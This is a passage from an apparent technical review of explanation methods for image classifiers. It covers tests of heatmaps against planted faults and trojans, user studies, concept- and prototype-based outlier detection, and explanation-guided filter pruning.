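- **Spurious background.** They pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting CNN correctly classified 97% of pictures of sky and forest with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.
- **Wrong labels.** They swapped "bird" and "dog" on 10% of the training images.
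- **Altered weights.** They reset the weights of a VGG-16 one layer at a time, starting from the top, as a programming error might.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave networks images unlike their training data, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits.

They then ran fifteen heatmap methods and compared the results using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

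For the spurious background, they compared each heatmap with one that the same method had produced for the background alone. The similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, which suggests that all fifteen methods marked the background. They also made a stricter comparison, using a mask with all the relevance on the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08. One of these two, VarGrad, had the highest score in the first comparison, 0.98, so a method's score can depend heavily on which comparison is used.

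To test whether heatmaps reveal wrong labels, the researchers compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, too high to reveal the error. This is unsurprising, since a bird's head is an obvious feature to use whether the image is labelled "bird" or "dog". The second network may also have failed to learn many of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2%, and if that was measured against the swapped labels, it may have learned as few as a third of them.

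As in the earlier sanity checks, Guided Backprop and some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation still produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers reset the top layers. Users of CRP should therefore check that their variant's heatmaps change when these layers are reset.

In the test with unfamiliar inputs, a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits were both given pictures of clothing. The simplest method, Gradient, produced similar-looking heatmaps from the two networks (0.70), but their rankings of the pixels by importance were practically uncorrelated (0.001). A program could therefore detect a difference that a person would miss. That difference alone would not show that an input was unfamiliar, because two networks trained on the same clothing might also rank the pixels differently.

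Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, then answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale.

| Fault | Median rating with Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | What participants mostly relied on |
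|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 3 | mixed reasons |
| Spurious background | 2, 2, 3 | unexpected regions in the heatmap |
| Wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 | wrong predictions |
| Top layer reset | rejected | wrong predictions |
| Unfamiliar breeds | not recommended | wrong predictions |

The last three faults made the network's answers visibly wrong, so nobody needed a heatmap to notice them. Heatmaps could help only with the first fault, reliance on backgrounds, because a network with that fault can still answer correctly when the backgrounds match. The heatmaps probably raised doubts, since the median fell from 4 to 2 with two of the methods, but some participants still recommended the network. The study had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of the drop they caused.

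### When nobody says what to look for

The second study addresses this gap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separated cues that users had been warned about from cues they had not. They planted three: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each accompanied one class in a set of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network f relied on a cue for class j, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

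spurious score = P( f(x with cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

Heatmaps from the faulty networks did mark the tag. Unfortunately, so did heatmaps from clean networks that ignored it. The table gives the similarity to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
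|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, network ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the Gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network was using it. The blurred background was harder to detect even for someone looking for it, with similarities of only 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays.

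The researchers also compared clean and faulty networks on images without the cue, to simulate a user who doesn't know about the cue and has no examples of it. They concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the tag or the stripes, which is almost inevitable because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods did produce rather different heatmaps for the two networks (similarities of 0.35 to 0.39). But networks trained from different random starting points also differ, and a real user would seldom have a clean network for comparison.

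*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends some of these methods. It measures how far explanations from faulty networks diverge from those of clean ones, and its scores can be compared across different types of explanation. A large divergence would show that the explanation contains a trace of the fault, but a person would still have to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation other than heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", for which the user supplies example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those concepts, but it didn't detect the blur. When they supplied only legitimate concepts, such as parts of the hand, the scores showed no sign of a problem.

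Two hundred people then rated dog classifiers on the same scale as before. Some were told about possible spurious cues and others were not. The median ratings were:

| Shown to participants | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

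Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants clearly rejected the faulty network only with TCAV, and only after a warning. Participants who were not warned did a little better than this suggests. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the faulty network 3 and the clean one 4, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations apparently made them hesitate, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and hesitating does not amount to finding the tag.

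The rating is also a rough measure. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking participants to name the fault would have been more informative. Although the paper describes its participants as practitioners, only 51 of the 200 identified themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

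For known cues, the spurious score is a strong alternative to any explanation. Someone who suspects a hospital tag can paste it onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many predictions change. Explanations are more useful when a cue is hard to add or remove realistically, such as the lighting in a photograph, but the failure with the blurred background suggests that heatmaps are weakest for this kind of cue.

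### Pointing at the right place

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of decoy datasets and faulty networks. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark of this kind with twelve trojans. A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong class. For one, they relabelled training photographs containing a fork as "cicada", and the network learned to do the same. Other triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley, or visual styles, such as wood grain. The pasted triggers changed the network's answer in at least 92% of cases, and the fork did so in 31%.

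Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on images with a pasted trigger and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector, even though the researchers had already done the hard part by supplying images that contained the trigger.

An earlier dataset, an8Flower, tests whether explanations highlight the right part of an image, using a network that has no fault. For *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) rendered a 3D model of a plant from 40 angles and varied only the feature that defined the class. One version has six classes that differ in flower colour. Another adds six classes in which the stem is coloured instead, so a network has to recognise both the colour and the part. In a third, one class has balls on the flower and the other has thorns on the stem. Cropping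 and rotating the pictures gives 1,000 images per class, each with a mask marking the relevant part.

The score for a heatmap is the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the heatmap and the mask divided by the area covered by either. If the mask covers 100 pixels, the heatmap highlights 150, and 75 of them overlap, the score is 75/175, or 0.43.

Their own method works at the level of features. It looks for a small set of filters whose activations predict the classes, and produces a heatmap for each of the relevant filters. With X for the filter responses to the training images and L for the labels, it chooses weights W that

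minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², where Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ≤ μ for every class j

A small μ forces most weights to zero, leaving few filters to display. On other datasets, switching off the chosen filters reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones, so the chosen filters mattered to the network. On an8Flower, the method overlapped with the masks more on average than the alternatives did, but it needed an extra selection step.

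This is encouraging for feature-level pictures, but the mask shows only where the classes differ. A network could distinguish balls from thorns by detecting balls and outputting "thorns" whenever it detects none, and a faithful heatmap would then leave the thorns unmarked. Oramas and colleagues recommend adding simple user studies to check that people find the explanations meaningful.

### Synthetic pictures of features

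A heatmap needs an image that contains the fault. Feature synthesis instead generates an image, or a patch to paste into one, that strongly activates a neuron or class, so it might reveal a trigger that nobody has photographed. Casper and colleagues tested seven such methods by showing people ten generated pictures per trojan. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a contest based on the benchmark, reports that crowdworkers had previously identified the trigger from eight options 49% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the pictures clearly helped. But choosing "fork" from a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and the methods had been aimed at the class that the trojan affected. The contest came closer to a real search by including four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) that teams could try to discover by any means, although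 the teams still knew that there was something to find.

*Don't trust your eyes* gives reasons to be cautious about feature visualisation, the best-known form of synthesis. Adding its fooling circuits to a network lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. But few users will encounter a deliberately rigged network, so the paper's test of an ordinary Inception-V1 is more relevant.

If a generated picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. The researchers measured the rank correlation r between the activations and rescaled it:

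similarity = (r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between those of different classes. A picture would score 1 if the network processed it like a real photograph of a cat, and 0 if the network processed it no more like a cat than it does a photograph of a pizza. The visualisations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

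The paper also proves a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. At best, a visualisation reveals the images that activate a unit most and least, with the two activation values f_max and f_min. Someone who has to predict the activation for another image can always guess the midpoint, with an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

No way of reading the two pictures is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general. If a unit responds most strongly to feathers, its picture of feathers would be the same whether it responded to doughnuts almost as strongly or not at all.

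This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead people about ordinary trained networks. The sanity check also covers only the last-layer units of one network. Still, the paper's recommendation to use these pictures for exploring and not for confirming seems right, and it fits the trojan experiments well. A generated picture that resembles a fork is a good reason to try photographs of forks. Neuhaus and colleagues did roughly this when they followed up generated pictures with real photographs of bird feeders. PFV, PRISM and CRP display features in real images, so the sanity check doesn't apply to them directly.

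### Would separate features help people more?

These studies mostly tested saliency maps, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper that other kinds of explanation might suit debugging better. A tool that separates features could show a tag separately, and one that clusters many explanations could reveal a pattern that isn't obvious in any single heatmap. For example, SpRAy revealed a network's reliance on image padding that manual inspection had missed. People using CRP recognised the influence of a planted border far more often than people using Integrated Gradients, but the researchers had asked participants specifically about the border.

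Adebayo and colleagues' second study includes a small test of ACE, an automatic concept discovery method that cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A quarter of the tagged images might still be enough to form a noticeable group, but the researchers did not report whether people would have noticed it.

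Sixt and colleagues tested the reply more directly. They generated pictures of two abstract animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs, and made colour and block shape correlate with the class. Then they changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the network, so they knew both what they had planted and what the network had learned. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour reversed 7.1%, and changing the block shape reversed 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

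The study divided 240 participants among three kinds of explanation and asked which attributes mattered to the network:

- a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's score
- concepts found by factorising the activations of one layer, each illustrated by example pictures with the relevant region highlighted
- counterfactuals, which gradually alter a picture to change the network's answer

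People who used the plain grid did better than those who used the concepts. Counterfactuals worked about as well as the grid overall, and helped people identify some attributes more accurately. Even with the grid, though, participants in a preliminary study had struggled to find both biases.

This is the most relevant result for PFV and PRISM, which also factorise activations and display the components. It shows that separating features does not automatically help people, and that a sorted grid of pictures is a useful baseline for comparison. But the concepts may have been poor. Even the five that Sixt and colleagues selected for their correlation with the network's score had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34. Components weighted by the class score, as in Neuhaus and colleagues' method, might have done better. The task was also designed to be difficult for explanations that highlight regions,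 because an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

More recent work has not answered the question. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants studied explanations and then predicted a classifier's decisions. One scenario involved a biased classifier of wolves and huskies. People predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had people mark spurious concepts for deletion from two kinds of network. The instructions explained the problem in advance, using snow behind wolves as an example, and the researchers had added some possibly spurious concepts to one network's list. The task therefore measures how well people judge suspicious concepts, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong.

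*When more precision is worse* (2026) points out that a cropped patch of background is easy to recognise as irrelevant. But when a concept is illustrated by whole scenes that all show a person in the same setting, the viewer has to notice the repeated background and then conclude that the network should not be using it. The paper cites several studies in which concept-based explanations helped people detect biases, including Adebayo and colleagues' second study, where participants clearly rejected the faulty network only after a warning.

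Two newer systems reduce the need for someone to notice the fault. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues factorise the activations of image patches into concepts and use gradients to identify the spurious ones. The method needs class labels but no labels for the bias. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent proposes biases, runs experiments on the classifier and revises its list according to the scores. The agent is told to consider lighting, camera angle and image quality as well as objects and settings. That might help with faults like the blurred background, which neither heatmaps nor TCAV could reliably detect even when the researchers knew it was there.

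## Detecting outliers from prototypes and concepts

An explanation can reveal a single unusual image as well as a fault that affects a whole network. If a network normally recognises flamingos by their feathers and red colour, a "flamingo" prediction based mainly on water is worth checking. A program can make this comparison automatically by describing each image by the features or training examples that support its prediction, then measuring how far that description is from what is usual for the class. In published tests, these scores sometimes detect outliers better than standard methods and sometimes worse. The tests mostly use images from other datasets or deliberately altered ones, so they provide little evidence on how well the scores detect mislabelled images.

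### Detectors that need no explanation

An outlier detector gives each image a score, and the user flags every image that scores above a threshold. AUROC, which appeared earlier as AUC, lets us compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. Suppose three normal images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.5 and 0.9. The outlier scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give normal images higher scores than outliers.

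When outliers are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Many papers also report FPR95, the share of outliers accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images.

The simplest detector uses the probability of the predicted class and treats a low value as suspicious. But softmax discards the overall size of the class scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 12 and 10. The energy method keeps the size:

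energy(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the score for class j. The energy is about −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second, so the first image looks more like an outlier.

The Mahalanobis method works with the features instead. It finds the mean activations μ_c of each class c in the training data, and takes the smallest of the distances

d_c(x)² = (x − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

where C is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1 above their means, d² is about 1.05. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, d² is 20. Both images are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but the second has a combination of features that the class almost never shows.

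### Similarity to real training images

Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, trained networks that explain their answers by example. They started with an ordinary CNN and trained a second network partly to imitate its answers. The second network compares each image with a fixed set of prototypes, which are real training images, and computes the class scores from the similarities. In the simplest version, the similarity to prototype pₖ is

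uₖ = max(0, g(x) · g(pₖ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(pₖ)‖))

where g gives the activations of the last convolutional layer, averaged over all positions. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces the 30% of prototypes that matter least to the predictions. The user sees the nearest prototypes, along with heatmaps of what they have in common with the new image.

The outlier score uses the same similarities. It averages them over the m most similar prototypes:

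outlier score = 1 − (1/m) Σ uₖ

If the two nearest prototypes have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score for m = 2 is 0.2.

Chong and colleagues tested this on LSUN, which has ten kinds of scene such as bedrooms and classrooms, and on PCam, which has patches of tissue with and without tumours. The LSUN networks had 100 prototypes and the PCam networks 40. One set of outliers for LSUN consisted of flower photographs from another dataset. For both datasets, the researchers also made outliers from the test images by drawing random strokes on them or altering their colours. The table gives the AUROC:

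| Method | LSUN: flowers | LSUN: strokes | LSUN: colours | PCam: strokes | PCam: colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CNN, class probability | 0.934 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.527 | 0.326 |
| Isolation forest | 0.678 | 0.687 | 0.482 | 0.723 | 0.580 |
| Generalised ODIN | 0.992 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.585 |
| Simple prototypes, nearest 20 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.852 | 0.574 | 0.358 |
| Simple prototypes, all | 0.739 | 0.473 | 0.630 | 0.511 | 0.820 |
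| Position-matching prototypes, nearest 20 | 0.984 | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.394 |
| Position-matching prototypes, all | 0.986 | 0.677 | 0.778 | 0.636 | 0.823 |

Isolation forest, a classic outlier detector, flags items that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. Generalised ODIN adds trained layers to the CNN. The position-matching network compares the image with each prototype cell by cell, which probably helps it detect strokes that averaging would blur.

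With the 20 nearest prototypes, both prototype networks did better than class probability on every LSUN test. But on PCam, using 20 prototypes led both networks to rank colour-altered images as more normal than the real ones. With all 40, they detected the altered images well. On LSUN strokes, using all the prototypes made the simple network worse than guessing. A user can't tell from the normal images which setting to use, and would need sample outliers to choose one. Chong and colleagues present their score as a way to avoid tuning such settings, but the number of prototypes used, m, is itself a setting, and the results depend heavily on it. Isolation forest, which gives no explanations, beat every prototype network on the PCam strokes.

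Networks with better heatmaps were also not necessarily better at detecting outliers. To compare heatmaps, Chong and colleagues disturbed image regions in order of relevance and measured how quickly the class score fell. On LSUN, the best heatmaps came from a network that gives more weight to the regions most similar to the prototype. Its AUROC for flowers with 20 prototypes was only 0.906, below that of the original CNN. The simple network had worse heatmaps than the original CNN but an AUROC of 0.993.

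Chong and colleagues also pruned 30% of the prototypes, along with the neurons associated with them, and trained the networks a little further. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which gave no sign that the simple network had become worse at detecting outliers. Its AUROC on PCam colours, using all remaining prototypes, fell from 0.820 to 0.584.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

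Chong's method explains the second network, which may reason differently from the one it imitates. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) can use an existing network as it is. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, describe each prediction by the relevance of every channel in a layer, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. They collect these lists of relevances, ν, over the training images of class k and fit a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters:

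pᵏ(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Cluster i has a mean μᵢ, a covariance matrix Cᵢ and a share λᵢ of the total. Each cluster represents one typical way of recognising the class. For "bald eagle", for example, there were separate clusters for eagles flying over water and eagles sitting on branches. The score of a new prediction is its log-likelihood,

Lᵏ(ν) = log pᵏ(ν)

and a low value marks an outlier. With a single cluster and a single channel, suppose that the relevance of "red" averages 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An image with 5% is three standard deviations below the mean, so its log-likelihood is 3²/2 = 4.5 lower than that of an average image.

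Subtracting the nearest μᵢ from ν then shows which features the network relied on more or less than usual. For one photograph of a flamingo, it relied more on water and less on red.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevances detect outliers better than activations do. They modelled eight ImageNet classes from one family of animals, such as snakes or primates, and treated images from five other classes in that family as outliers. Averaged over the layers, relevances reached an AUROC of 0.709 on VGG-16, 0.788 on ResNet-18 and 0.828 on EfficientNet-B0, while the better of two activation measures reached 0.558, 0.608 and 0.602. PRISM clusters colours computed from activations, so this result gives some reason to expect relevances to suit outlier detection better. However, the networks had also been trained on the outlier classes, so they had learned features that distinguish those animals.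 They might lack such features for a species they had never seen.

The second test used images from other datasets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the same three architectures and four sets of outliers:

| Method | CUB-200 (bird species) | CIFAR-10 (small images of ten classes) | ImageNet (first 50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.959 |
| Energy | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
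| Mahalanobis | 0.808 | 0.647 | 0.843 |
| PCX | 0.980 | 0.872 | 0.991 |

PCX's large lead over energy on bird species comes mostly from EfficientNet-B0, where energy averages only 0.708 and PCX 0.971. On the other two networks, energy averages about 0.957 and PCX 0.985. The ImageNet test is too easy to show which of the best methods is better, because the first 50 classes are all fish, birds, amphibians and reptiles, while the outliers are mostly scenes and textures.

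PCX differs more from other detection methods when it fails, because its relevances can help explain the mistake. VGG-16 classified a blurred photograph from LSUN as "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted it as normal. The relevances showed that a channel for blur made the photograph resemble a typical tie. Many training images of ties have poor resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with the class. A high energy score could not have revealed this fault. However, Dreyer and colleagues do not report how many wrongly accepted images they could explain in this way.

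### Outliers that become normal

PCX also flagged an ostrich behind a fence, a bald eagle exhibit hanging in a room, and a low-resolution picture of an ambulance. The networks classified all three correctly. These are atypical images of the right class, and anyone cleaning a dataset would probably want to keep at least the first two.

An outlier detector can treat mislabelled images as typical if the class it was fitted to contains enough of them. ImageNet's "passenger car" class is meant for railway carriages, but it contains so many buses that they formed a separate cluster. Leopard Lacewing butterflies also formed a cluster in the class for lacewings, which are different insects, as did tigers in the "tiger cat" class. Dreyer and colleagues found these errors by looking at the typical images of each cluster, so the images were more useful here than the outlier score. They don't report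 how many mislabelled images this inspection found or missed.

Whether a group counts as unusual also depends on the number of clusters. In the class "carton", photographs of cats sitting in cartons lay far from the rest when the researchers used a single cluster, but formed their own cluster when the researchers used more. Typical predictions can also rest on the wrong features. The most characteristic feature of "carton" was a watermark, so a carton without one might look more suspicious than a carton the network recognised by its watermark.

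### Objects in mixed clusters

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *GCPV*, looked for outliers by clustering, as Szandała and Maciejewski had proposed to do with PRISM. They worked with two object detectors, YOLOv5 and SSD, which locate objects in photographs as well as naming them. For each object, the program searches for channel weights vₖ that reproduce the object's outline from the feature maps:

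outline ≈ P(Σₖ vₖ Aᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is the feature map of channel k, and P enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The outline comes from human annotations. The list of weights then represents the object, and the program groups similar lists into a tree of clusters.

Under the looser of two rules, a good cluster must contain at least 5% of the objects and have a purity of at least 80%, meaning that at least 80% of its members belong to one category. The stricter rule allows clusters half that size but requires 90% purity. For example, a cluster of 17 cars and 3 trucks is 85% pure, so it could pass the first rule but not the second. Mikriukov and colleagues repeated the clustering 50 times with different samples, usually of 100 objects per category. They called an object "hard" if it landed in a bad cluster in more than half of the draws.

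They then showed motorcycles, cars and elephants that were hard for both networks. Most of these objects were small, partly hidden or only partly in the picture. Mikriukov and colleagues note that they had not used the layers that encode small objects, so some objects may have seemed unusual only for that reason.

The paper has no set of known outliers and reports no AUROC, so it illustrates the search for outliers without measuring how well the method detects them. It also doesn't report whether the two networks missed the hard objects more often than other objects, which the existing annotations could have shown. Ranking the objects by size would be a useful baseline, since it needs no network and might find many of the same objects.

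### What the leading components leave out

PFV and PRISM keep the three components with the most variance and discard the rest. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) detects outliers from the part that such a reduction discards. As *In or Out?* (2023) summarises the idea, the meaningful features of normal images lie in a low-dimensional "principal space", while the features of outliers should also extend outside it.

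Wang and colleagues take the activations just before the class scores, shift them so that the constants in the last layer disappear, and compute the D leading directions over 200,000 training images. These directions span the principal space. The shifted activations of a new image x split into a part inside this space and a remainder r(x) perpendicular to it, whose length ‖r(x)‖ is the residual score. For example, suppose there are three directions and the principal space keeps the first two. Images at (3, 4, 0.1) and (3, 4, 2) have the same first two coordinates, but their residual scores are 0.1 and 2.

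The full method, Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), adds the residual to the energy:

ViM(x) ~ α‖r(x)‖ − ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sign ~ means that both sides rank images in the same order. The constant α scales the residual so that its average size on the training images matches that of the highest class score. An image is therefore suspicious if it has a large residual, low class scores or both.

The AUROC results below are for BiT, a CNN trained on ImageNet-1k:

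| Method | OpenImage-O | Texture | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.842 | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.571 | 0.773 |
| Energy | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.636 | 0.785 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.831 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.866 |
| Residual | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 | 0.909 |

OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that people checked one by one, iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool detectors. The residual alone was excellent on textures but poor on iNaturalist, whose images also had the smallest residuals on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that separating iNaturalist from ImageNet requires fine distinctions between classes, which the residual doesn't capture. The combination, ViM, had the highest average on all six networks they tested, although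 on one, a vision transformer, it beat Mahalanobis by only 0.002. ViM is still far from reliable, since on BiT a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 41% of the outliers.

Part of PCX's lead over Mahalanobis may come from the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues got an average Mahalanobis score of 0.866 from the layer just before the class scores, but only 0.56 when they included earlier layers. In the PCX experiment, Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, where Mahalanobis scored as low as 0.169 for VGG-16 on one set of outliers.

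An outlier may therefore differ from normal images mainly in components that a three-colour picture does not show. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues kept 512 or 1,000 directions, not three, and used activations that describe the whole image instead of single positions. PFV also computes its components from the batch it displays, so a very strange image in a small batch can contribute enough variance to get its own colour. This may have happened with the odd-looking dog and cat in Bakken and colleagues' batch. An automatic detector would lose this advantage, because its components would need to be fixed in advance on normal images. A fair test would fix the components this way, then compare the AUROC of the three displayed components with the AUROC of the discarded ones on the same outliers.

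### Which images a detector should flag

Benchmarks usually treat one dataset as normal and take outliers from other datasets that share none of its classes. *OpenOOD* (2022) distinguishes near-OOD images, which differ only in what they show, from far-OOD images, which also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two other collections of small photographs. Many of the outliers in the PCX experiment were far-OOD. The test on related animals is closer to near-OOD, except that the networks had earlier been trained on those animals.

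The labels in these benchmarks can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that many images in two commonly used sets of scenes are indistinguishable from normal ImageNet images, and that the texture "bubbly" overlaps with ImageNet's class "bubble". A detector that correctly accepts a photograph of bubbles would then be marked wrong. For OpenImage-O, they had at least two reviewers compare each photograph with its ten most likely ImageNet classes and kept only those the reviewers agreed were outliers.

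*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds a harder setting called full-spectrum detection, in which the detector must reject unfamiliar objects but accept familiar ones that look different from the training images. According to *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the familiar images in the ImageNet version include corrupted images, images in other styles and newly collected photographs of the training classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* found this setting a significant challenge for every approach it examined, although training with altered images helped.

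Chong and colleagues used the opposite definition. In their experiment, a classroom with altered colours was an outlier that the detector should flag, whereas a full-spectrum benchmark would probably count it as a normal classroom. Under the benchmark's definition, their high scores for altered colours could reflect false alarms, and flagging the blurred ambulance would count as an error for PCX. Either definition can be appropriate, depending on the application. A hospital may want to flag a badly stained tissue sample even if the network classifies it correctly, while a photo app should accept a dog in unusual light.

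A detector that compares images with their predicted class can miss mislabelled ones, because a coyote labelled "timber wolf" may be a typical coyote. PCX could instead compute the log-likelihood for the class on the label, and flag the image if its relevances for "timber wolf" looked unlike those of wolves. The obvious baseline is the search for very confident errors that Alsallakh and colleagues carried out with Blocks. Dreyer and colleagues did not compare the two methods, which would have required only a few hundred deliberately swapped labels.

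## Choosing filters to prune by inspection and by relevance score

Pruning is easier to test than the other proposed uses, because anyone can delete filters and measure the accuracy, size and speed of the remaining network. It is harder to tell whether an explanation helped, because a pruned network usually gets fine-tuning, a further round of training, and often recovers so well that the choice of filters hardly matters. A person can use explanations to choose filters by inspecting visualizations of them, or a program can rank the filters by relevance.

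### From scores to a pruning plan

*CNNPruner* describes a tool that combines scores with pictures. Its first score, sensitivity, estimates how much the loss L (the measure of error that training reduces) would change without a given filter. Deleting every filter in turn to find out would take too long, so the tool uses the slope of the loss. If f is the filter's output, then

L(f = 0) ≈ L(f) − (∂L/∂f) · f

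sensitivity = |(∂L/∂f) · f|

If the output is 5 and the loss rises by 0.02 for each unit of output, the estimated change in the loss is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. This estimate is called the Taylor criterion, after the Taylor expansion it uses.

Sensitivity varies a little each time the tool computes it, because the training images arrive in a different order. The tool therefore repeats the calculation five times, ranks the filters each time, and defines instability as the average distance of a filter's rank from its own mean:

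instability = (1/n) Σᵢ |rankᵢ − mean rank|

A filter with ranks 3, 9, 5, 12 and 6 has a mean rank of 7 and an instability of 2.8. The researchers treat high instability as a sign that a filter is unimportant, because filters with small sensitivities change rank most easily. This is only roughly right, since a filter whose output is always zero would stay at the bottom of every ranking, so it could be useless yet perfectly stable. The case studies don't compare pruning plans made with and without instability, so we can't tell what instability adds.

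The tool shows each filter as a bubble, placed by sensitivity and sized by instability. The user drags a slider to mark the least sensitive filters for removal, and these make up the pruning plan. The tool deletes them, fine-tunes the network, and shows how far accuracy fell, how long it took to recover and what happened to each class. If the result is poor, the user can return to an earlier version of the network and try a different plan.

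To help the user revise the list of filters to prune, the tool shows what each filter responds to in a chosen photograph. It uses guided backpropagation to trace each filter's activation back to the pixels. In a photograph of a mountain, two filters picked out the outline and two the texture. The user can then add a filter to the list or remove one from it.

Two of the three case studies didn't need these pictures. In one, the tool automatically pruned a small network for handwritten digits from 96 filters to 14. In the other, the researchers pruned a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, using the scores and the accuracy curves to decide how much to remove each time. They cut its parameters by 99.44%, while accuracy fell only from 92.76% to 92.64%. Their plan took 91 passes through the training data, compared with 110 for halving the network automatically and then making finer adjustments.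 This comparison is based on one run of each strategy and excludes the time the person spent at the screen.

### Rescuing the "buildings" class

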